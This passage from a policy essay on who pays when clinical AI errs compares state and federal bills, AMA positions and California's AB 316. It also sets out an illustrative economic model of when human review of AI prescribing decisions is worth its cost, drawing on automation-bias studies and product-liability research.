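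Regulators would find it hard to slow the company down. Other licensing boards could not discipline clinicians for relying on a licensed system within its permitted scope, so a protest like the one by Utah's medical board would have little effect. A new rule that materially restricted AI practice would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board that reserves only four seats for licensed clinicians. If the agency misses its deadline for deciding an application, usually 90 days, the company automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days once it swears that it meets the requirements.

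Two states have considered versions of the idea. The Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) would create the same type of licence and a "board of autonomous medical practice". According to BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026), it was introduced on March 18 and got no further than committee. BillTrack50 also lists an Idaho bill that includes a "liability waiver". The Iowa bill came after the institute's first draft, the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), but five months before version 2.0, which came out in August. Most legislatures had finished for the year by then, so the new version will get its first real chance in 2027. It may spread further because ALEC, a conservative group that circulates model laws among state legislators, has posted it on its website as the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

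### Protection for doctors who use AI as intended

In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a brief that assigns separate responsibilities for clinical AI to doctors, developers and health care organisations. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much of the system is outside their control.

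In November the AMA turned this into a request for legislation. It wants federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The AMA also wants organisations that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for its harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

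This would reverse what some regulators have recommended. The Federation of State Medical Boards issued principles that the AMA read as making the doctor solely liable for harm from AI tools. The AMA objected, and Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA, told Law360 that liability should be shared.

The AMA's best example is an AI system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the doctor cannot check what information it used. But the same rule could excuse a doctor who approved the blood thinner without opening the hospital's letter, which was in the chart. An older policy, quoted in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), is more careful and would protect doctors only if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about the technology's quality and safety.

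Vendors could also easily exploit the phrase "as intended". OpenAI's terms already tell users of its healthcare product to verify its information. If every manual required doctors to check every output, a doctor who missed an error could lose the protection for not checking properly. A legislature could prevent this by protecting doctors who did whatever checks were reasonable in the time they had.

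A hospital might similarly get around the rule on required tools by calling its renewal software optional and then scheduling 200 renewals an hour, which no doctor could manage without it. For the rule to work, a court would have to treat that schedule as a requirement to use the software.

### How others would respond

Hospitals partly agree with the AMA. Bettelheim reports that they generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI, since hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in a "black box". They have less reason to welcome the AMA's rule that would make them liable for the tools they require doctors to use. Hospitals often standardise on one system because it is safer and cheaper than letting every doctor choose.

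AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has concentrated on federal regulation. It wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals want vendors to do the monitoring.

A patient's lawyer would probably worry most about losing the doctor as a defendant before the vendor is clearly liable. Suppose again that a patient loses $1 million and the jury puts 20% of the fault on the doctor, 50% on the clinic and 30% on the vendor. Suppose also that a new law protects the doctor, each defendant owes only its own share, and nobody else takes over the doctor's. The patient cannot recover $200,000 of her loss. If the vendor also wins its case, as HeartWise did, she cannot recover another $300,000. The vendor's compulsory insurance would not help, because the vendor would owe her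 nothing.

Suing the vendor is difficult even with a good case. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to get information about an AI product's inner workings or to propose a reasonable alternative design. It would be fairer to protect the doctor only when another insured party takes over the doctor's share of the liability. The AMA's older policy could also help with evidence, because under it anyone who imposes or enforces a secrecy clause covering an AI system's flaws, or harm to patients, becomes liable for the harm.

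Under the AMA's liability rules, doctors would gain from dropping review, because an autonomous system would relieve them of both the work and much of the risk. The hospital would gain less if it was the one that required the system. The AMA does not want doctors to drop review, however. In June it adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool and call for doctors to oversee it, as its AMA press release explains. In November it went further with a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, which it describes in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

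That puts it in direct conflict with the Cicero Institute. A resolution proposed to the AMA's private practice section in March had named the institute's model bill and called for laws against using AI as a substitute for a doctor in prescribing. Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on AI, argues in the association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that replacing doctors' decisions with autonomous agents would break down the relationship between doctor and patient. In its bill, the institute warns against regulation that protects "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Both sides have money at stake, so their motives are little help in deciding who is right.

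### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that an AI caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used it may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law is not limited to medicine, and it covers an AI laboratory, a start-up that adapts its model, and a clinic that uses the result.

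California's statute bars an argument close to the one Air Canada made when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A clinic in California could not avoid liability by arguing that its software renewed the blood thinner by itself.

The clinic would keep most of its other defences, because AB 316 expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The clinic could still argue that it tested the software carefully and could not have foreseen the error, which is often what a defendant means by blaming the AI's autonomy. The patient still has to prove negligence or a defect, and the law does not make the clinic vicariously liable for its software.

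AB 316 could matter more when a jury divides the blame. If a jury could assign 30% of the fault to the clinic, 30% to the vendor and 40% to "the AI", a patient with $1 million in pain and suffering damages would lose $400,000, because software cannot pay and California does not generally make the other defendants cover its share of such damages. The new law gives her lawyer a clear argument that the full $1 million must be divided among people and companies. A court might well have reached that result without the law, since software is not a legal person.

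Courts have had less than a year to apply AB 316, so these limits are still mostly guesswork. The coordinated California suits over ChatGPT may not test them well, because the main dispute there is whether ChatGPT is a product, and much of the alleged harm happened before the law took effect.

Under the law, a clinic that removes its pharmacist cannot then blame the machine, which takes away one possible incentive to drop review. A larger incentive remains, because a clinic without a pharmacist does not have to pay for a careless reviewer's mistakes.

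### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced three bills in 2025 that would change who pays or who may prescribe. All three went to committee, and they will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

| Bill | Main change | Who gains from dropping review |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | A federal product liability claim against AI developers | Mainly clinics |
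| RISE Act | Conditional immunity for developers when professionals use their AI | Not the developer, which could lose its immunity |
| Healthy Technology Act | AI can count as a prescriber under federal drug law | Companies that sell prescribing AI |

The AI LEAD Act, from the Democratic senator Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would settle the dispute over whether AI software is a product by treating it as one. Patients could sue a developer for a defective design or inadequate warnings. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to the companies using its system, which might invalidate caps like those in AI laboratories' standard agreements. A clinic would be liable mainly if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. A clinic could therefore stop having pharmacists review the system's decisions and leave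 the developer to face the federal claim, though state negligence law would still apply to the clinic. Durbin is retiring in January, so the bill would need a new Democratic sponsor.

The RISE Act, proposed by the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, would do nearly the opposite. A developer would be immune from civil claims over its AI's errors when a professional, such as a doctor, used the AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish information about how the model works and tell professionals about its known weaknesses. It would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. The disclosures could help a hospital choose a system. But because the immunity depends on a professional being involved, a vendor would have a strong reason to keep a doctor's name on each renewal and no comparable reason to give the doctor time to read it. The result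 would be the same as in HeartWise, but the vendor wouldn't need a carefully drafted licence to achieve it.

Republican congressman David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state permits it and the FDA has authorised the system. The bill does not deal with liability, but it might affect who pays. If FDA authorisation became the way to get permission to prescribe, a company like Doctronic might gain the preemption defence it now lacks. Some patients would then be unable to sue the company, and its software would have replaced the doctor they could have sued instead.

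## What each rule rewards: the cases compared with numbers

Economists judge a liability rule mainly by what it encourages people to do before anyone gets hurt. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compared the two main rules on that basis, leaving aside legal costs, attitudes to risk and who ends up richer or poorer.

Both rules can lead a company to take the right amount of care. Under strict liability, the company pays for every injury, so it adds a safeguard whenever the safeguard costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence, it spends the least by taking the care the law requires, which is the right amount if courts set that level correctly.

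The rules differ in how much of a risky activity they encourage. Under negligence, a vendor that has taken due care owes nothing for the injuries that still happen, so it can ignore them when it decides how many prescription renewals to automate. Suppose an automated renewal is worth $15 more to the patient and the clinic than an appointment, but causes $20 more in expected injuries. A careful vendor would still sell it under negligence. Under strict liability, the vendor would have to charge $20 more, and the clinic would go back to appointments. Frank Pasquale argues similarly in an essay for Brookings that strict liability would discourage companies from automating work that still needs human expertise, though he would let legislatures limit the damages to avoid deterring too much.

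*Strict Liability versus Negligence* assumes, for simplicity, that courts can easily tell whether someone took due care, which is a big assumption for software. The basic comparison also depends on victims making claims and on defendants being able to pay what they owe. Economists call defendants who can't pay "judgment-proof".

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple model can show when human review is worth paying for, and when the party in charge will pay for it. The values below are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

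| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| p | Chance that a decision contains a harmful error | 1 in 5,000 |
| H | Average harm from such an error | $100,000 |
| c | Share of harmful errors that a reviewer catches in time | 0.5 |
| r | Cost of one review | $2 |
| q | Share of harm that ever leads to compensation | 0.1 |
| s | Share of that compensation that the deciding party pays | 1 |

Review is worth its cost to society if c × p × H is greater than r. Here the average decision has an expected harm (p × H) of $20. A reviewer who catches half the errors prevents $10 of that harm at a cost of $2, a net gain of $8 per decision.

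If the software improves and p falls tenfold, to 1 in 50,000, the same $2 review prevents only $1 of harm. Dropping it is the right decision because the money could prevent more injuries elsewhere, even though some patients will suffer injuries that a reviewer would have prevented. The review breaks even at an error rate of 1 in 25,000.

A clinic would need good evidence before relying on an error rate as low as 1 in 25,000. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a standard rule for 95% confidence, which divides three by the error rate to get the number of audits needed. Here that is 75,000 audits, none of which may find an error, and at $2 each they would cost $150,000. The audits would be much weaker evidence if auditors missed half the errors, so the checks would have to be more careful than an ordinary review.

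Review can also be worthwhile for one group of patients even when it isn't worthwhile on average. At a rate of 1 harmful error per 50,000 renewals, a million renewals contain about 20 harmful errors. Suppose 15 of them are among 50,000 blood-thinner renewals for patients who have recently been in hospital. Reviewing only those renewals costs $100,000 and prevents $750,000 of harm, while reviewing all one million costs $2 million and prevents $1 million of harm.

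Nominal review usually wastes money. With p back at 1 in 5,000, a reviewer who catches only 5% of errors prevents $1 of harm per decision, so a $2 review loses $1. A signature that takes a few seconds might cost only 20 cents, for a gain of 80 cents per decision. But a proper review gains $8, and a pharmacist who sees the doctor's name may check less carefully.

### Why a clinic drops a review worth keeping

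The party that decides whether to keep review bears only part of the harm, so it compares r with s × q × c × p × H, the part of the prevented harm that it would otherwise pay for. With q at 0.1, a review that prevents $10 of harm saves the clinic $1 and costs it $2, so the clinic drops the review.

| Share of harm compensated (q) | Deciding party's share (s) | What a review saves that party | Worth $2 to it? |
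|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100% | 100% | $10 | Yes |
| 50% | 100% | $5 | Yes |
| 50% | 30% | $1.50 | No |
| 10% | 100% | $1 | No |

A contract can correct for a low s. If half the harm leads to compensation, and the clinic pays 30% of it and the vendor 70%, each review saves the vendor $3.50. The vendor could give the clinic $1 towards every review, and both would be better off. A contract can't correct for a low q, however. When only 10% of the harm leads to compensation, a $2 review saves all the defendants together only $1, so no such deal is possible.

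The formula also overstates the clinic's financial incentive to keep a reviewer, because it assumes that a patient's chance of compensation is the same with or without one. A patient harmed after a careless review has a person to blame, whereas one harmed by software alone may have no negligent defendant. Suppose this chance, q, is 0.1 with a reviewer and 0.02 without one. With review, $10 of harm per decision remains, and the clinic pays $1 of it plus $2 for the reviewer. Without review, the harm doubles to $20, but the clinic pays only 40 cents, saving $2.60 per decision. Even if the reviewer worked for free, the clinic would pay 60 cents more per decision with review than without it.

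### A million decisions without review

At a rate of one harmful error per 5,000 decisions, a million unreviewed decisions contain about 200 harmful errors and cause $20 million of harm. Suppose the vendor has a malpractice policy that pays up to $3 million in total, the example in the Cicero Institute's model bill. If every harmed patient claimed successfully, the policy would cover 15% of the harm. But if only 10% of the harm leads to compensation, successful claims come to $2 million and the policy looks more than adequate. A regulator who based the insurance requirement on past claims would therefore set it far below the harm caused.

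Now suppose the vendor could halve p by spending $5 million. That would prevent $10 million of harm, so it is clearly worth doing. Whether the vendor does it depends on what it would have paid:

| The vendor's position | Pays without the fix | Pays with the fix | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pays for all the harm | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Pays for 10% of it | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
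| Owes for all of it, but has only $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | Nothing |

Only the first vendor would buy the fix. The second might if it had more customers, since the fix saves it $1 per decision and would pay for itself after five million decisions, compared with 500,000 for society. A large vendor may therefore invest in safety even when few patients claim. Human review lacks this advantage because a clinic pays for every review, while a vendor pays for the fix once.

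*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) questions whether victims' reluctance to sue and injurers' inability to pay affect prevention in the same way. They differ in at least one respect. A start-up with $500,000 gains nothing from a safeguard that reduces a possible $2 million injury to $1 million, because it would lose everything either way, but it does gain from making the injury less likely. When patients rarely sue, a company has less reason to reduce either the severity or the likelihood of an injury.

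Negligence can sometimes give the vendor a stronger incentive to buy the fix than strict liability does. Suppose 30% of the harm leads to compensation. Under strict liability, the fix reduces the vendor's bill from $6 million to $3 million, which saves less than the $5 million it costs. Under negligence, if courts expect a reasonable vendor to have the fix, the vendor owes $6 million without it and nothing with it, so it buys the fix. But this works only if the court knows about the fix and makes a vendor without it pay for every injury. If the court awards damages only for injuries that the fix would have prevented, the vendor again saves only $3 million and has no financial reason to buy it.

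A vendor whose contract passes all liability to the clinician saves nothing in any of these examples. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, argue that this arrangement gives software companies no incentive to make their systems work better than profits require. They add that companies may sell a product with known problems and accept the lawsuits if that is more profitable. Hospitals will stop buying software that makes obvious mistakes, but they are much less likely to notice a harmful error in one renewal out of 5,000.

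### How many errors reviewers catch

The value of 0.5 for c was illustrative. In experiments, c depends heavily on the task and on how the AI presents its answer. The main problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians on multiple-choice dermatology questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, and could change the first answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had first answered correctly and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 cases.

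That 65% overstates c because it leaves out the cases where the physician was also wrong at first. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and that the physician's final answer was right in 31 of those, so c is about a third. At that rate, the $2 review in the model prevents $6.67 of harm and is still worthwhile.

Physicians gave up a right answer much more often when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. They kept their own answer in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source supported the AI. These samples are small, and the experimenters did not choose which answers had convincing citations, so the true effect could be quite different. Still, citations that a vendor adds to help reviewers check the AI's work might lead them to check it less.

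Training does not seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got unaltered recommendations, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients. The first group's top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, and the second group's was right 76.1% of the time. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the second group was right in roughly 62% of those.

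Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' from 82% to 46%. The AI was simulated and made far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures do not apply directly to practice.

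Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.3% among qualified radiographers and 9.6% among students. In a randomised trial of lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 of those counted as harm from adopting its error. The pathologists were plainly not copying every AI answer, but they did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since some pathologists may have got those cases wrong with or without the AI.

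Reviewers can catch most errors when the errors are common and visible. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of almost nine-tenths. Omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing, as when a doctor approves a renewal from a summary that leaves out the hospital's letter.

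The same review cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, that is $9 per note, and a $2 review lasts only one minute. In the model, a doctor's review that costs $9 is worthwhile only if it catches at least 45% of harmful errors. A hospital that budgets for one-minute reviews therefore can't assume they will be as accurate as longer, more careful ones.

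Better software may also make reviewers less careful. Lijo models a worker who checks AI drafts only for as long as checking seems worthwhile. As the AI improves, the worker checks less. In the basic model these effects cancel out, so the proportion of finished work containing an error stays the same until the AI is good enough that the worker stops checking completely. With p at 1 in 5,000 and c at 0.5, one decision in 10,000 takes effect with a harmful error, and that rate would not change if p halved and reviewers relaxed in this way.

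Lijo tested part of the theory on AI reviewers that checked figures in short business briefs. When he told a reviewer that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and the share of briefs that went out with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. People may respond less sharply, but a vendor that advertises a falsely low error rate could do harm both through its product's mistakes and by making reviewers less likely to catch them.

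### How few patients claim

The assumption that 10% of harm leads to compensation may be too high. In *Only 8% of major preventable adverse events after hip arthroplasty*, Magnéli, Unbeck and colleagues (2019) searched the records of 1,998 Swedish hip-replacement patients for serious injuries that better care could have prevented. Patients had filed claims for only 8% of these injuries with the insurer that covers all publicly funded care.

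Sweden's result is especially discouraging because its patients do not have to prove that anyone was careless. American patients usually do, and they also need a lawyer who will take the case, so they probably claim even less often for similar injuries. Norway also has a no-fault system. *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events* reports a survey there in which about 40% of people who said they had suffered medical harm had considered complaining, but only about 10% had complained in writing.

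A British-style insurer or a no-fault fund would therefore not raise q by itself, because patients would still have to suspect an error before claiming.

Public information about errors may matter as much as the rules for claiming. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected reports of problems with 100 categories of medical device in a database it did not disclose. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied this database and found that the availability of public reports substantially affected the likelihood of litigation. A public register of errors by medical AI might therefore strengthen vendors' incentives even if the liability rules stayed the same.

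Courts could in theory make up for missing claims by multiplying damages. If only one injured patient in ten gets compensation, each would have to receive $1 million for a $100,000 injury. In the example of a million decisions, the 20 patients who win their claims would receive $20 million in total, equal to the full harm. But the vendor with a $3 million policy could not pay them, so its incentive would still be too weak. Charging the vendor for errors found in random audits, as a compensation fund might, would avoid this problem because the charges would arrive long before a lawsuit.

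### Does liability make medicine safer?

Making companies pay for more of the harm might lead them to abandon useful products instead of improving them, and there is good evidence that this can happen. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what followed the 1990 bankruptcy of Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants. Vitek's patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants.

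Many suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of medical implants of any kind. New patents for implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices, even after the researchers excluded jaw and breast implants. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had better access to other suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants is a less likely explanation. The suppliers' own innovation did not suffer, because implants were a small part of their business.

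In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not subtract the cost of any injuries those devices might have caused.

An AI laboratory that sells a general-purpose model to medical start-ups is in much the same position as DuPont. It may earn little from each start-up, yet it is the obvious defendant if one goes bankrupt. If its liability is too unpredictable, it may forbid medical use. But DuPont supplied a raw material for someone else's design, whereas the laboratory's model may itself renew the blood thinner. An exemption as broad as the one in 1998 would therefore protect a company that could have prevented the error.

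Lawsuits against the makers themselves have had milder effects. Galasso and Luo's study of litigation followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced major lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell new products of that type. The litigation lasted seven years on average, and applications recovered soon after it ended. Applications for other types of device did not decline, and neither did the companies' patenting. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries.

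One possible reason for the delay is that a plaintiff's lawyer may use a redesign as evidence that the old version was defective. If so, an AI vendor facing lawsuits might hold back an update that patients need. Some courts limit this use of redesigns, and a legislature could protect safety updates in the same way.

The study also found that lawsuits over devices with the FDA's strictest approval declined after the *Riegel* ruling in 2008. If litigation makes later devices safer, preemption may harm future patients as well as those who lose their claims.

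Protecting doctors might weaken the demand for safer technology too. In earlier work, the same two economists found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less reason to buy products that reduce the risk of injury. The American Medical Association's proposed shield for doctors could have a similar effect unless the vendor or hospital took over their liability. However, patent counts don't measure how many patients the inventions help.

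### The nine cases side by side

A rule encourages safer AI when the company that can change the software pays for its errors, and it encourages oversight when whoever hires the reviewers saves money by catching those errors. The software company and the party that hires the reviewers are often different. HeartWise could improve its software, but the clinic faced the negligence claim. Under the European directive, a hospital pays for a review that mostly saves the vendor money.

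The ratings below are rough judgements about how the rules compare with one another. Even an incentive rated "strong" is much weaker than it should be if only 8% or 10% of harm leads to a claim.

| Case | Who pays | Incentive for safer AI | Incentive for oversight | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartWise screening | Possibly the doctors and clinic; the vendor if its advertising was fraudulent | Weak | Moderate for the clinic; the vendor needs only a signature | The vendor benefits from a doctor's final say, however brief the review |
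| Vaccines | At first the maker, if nobody warned the patient; now mostly a fund that buyers finance | Moderate under the court rulings; weak under a flat levy | Moderate under the rulings; weak under the fund | Patients may be unable to use a warning, and safer makers pay the same levy |
| LumineticsCore | The vendor for its algorithm, by its own promise; the clinic for misuse | Strong while the promise holds | Weak for checking results; moderate for correct use | Preemption may leave a patient with nobody to sue |
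| Doctronic in Utah | The company; perhaps the named prescriber | Moderate, if it can pay and cannot enforce a waiver | Strong in phase one; weak later | Patients may never discover the error |
| UnitedHealth and Cigna | The insurer, often only the benefit it already owed | Weak, because wrongful denials save money | Moderate, while plans promise that doctors decide | Insurers can reword the promise or have doctors sign in bulk |
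| Self-driving cars | In Britain, the insurer first; in America, often the driver and sometimes the maker | Moderate to strong | Strong in Britain against relying on a person who cannot respond in time | Harm from a medical error is harder to recognise than a crash |
| European product liability | The manufacturer, without proof of carelessness | Strong | Weak for hospitals | Claims against hospitals still depend on national law |
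| Contracts and insurance | Mostly the hospital, once the vendor reaches its cap | Weak under standard terms | Moderate, if insurers reward reviewers who catch errors | Caps, exclusions and updates that harm many patients at once |
| American proposals and statutes | A licensed company, the vendor or the hospital, depending on the law | Moderate; weaker with damage caps or immunity | Mostly weak; the RISE Act rewards a professional's name | A law may excuse one defendant without making another pay |
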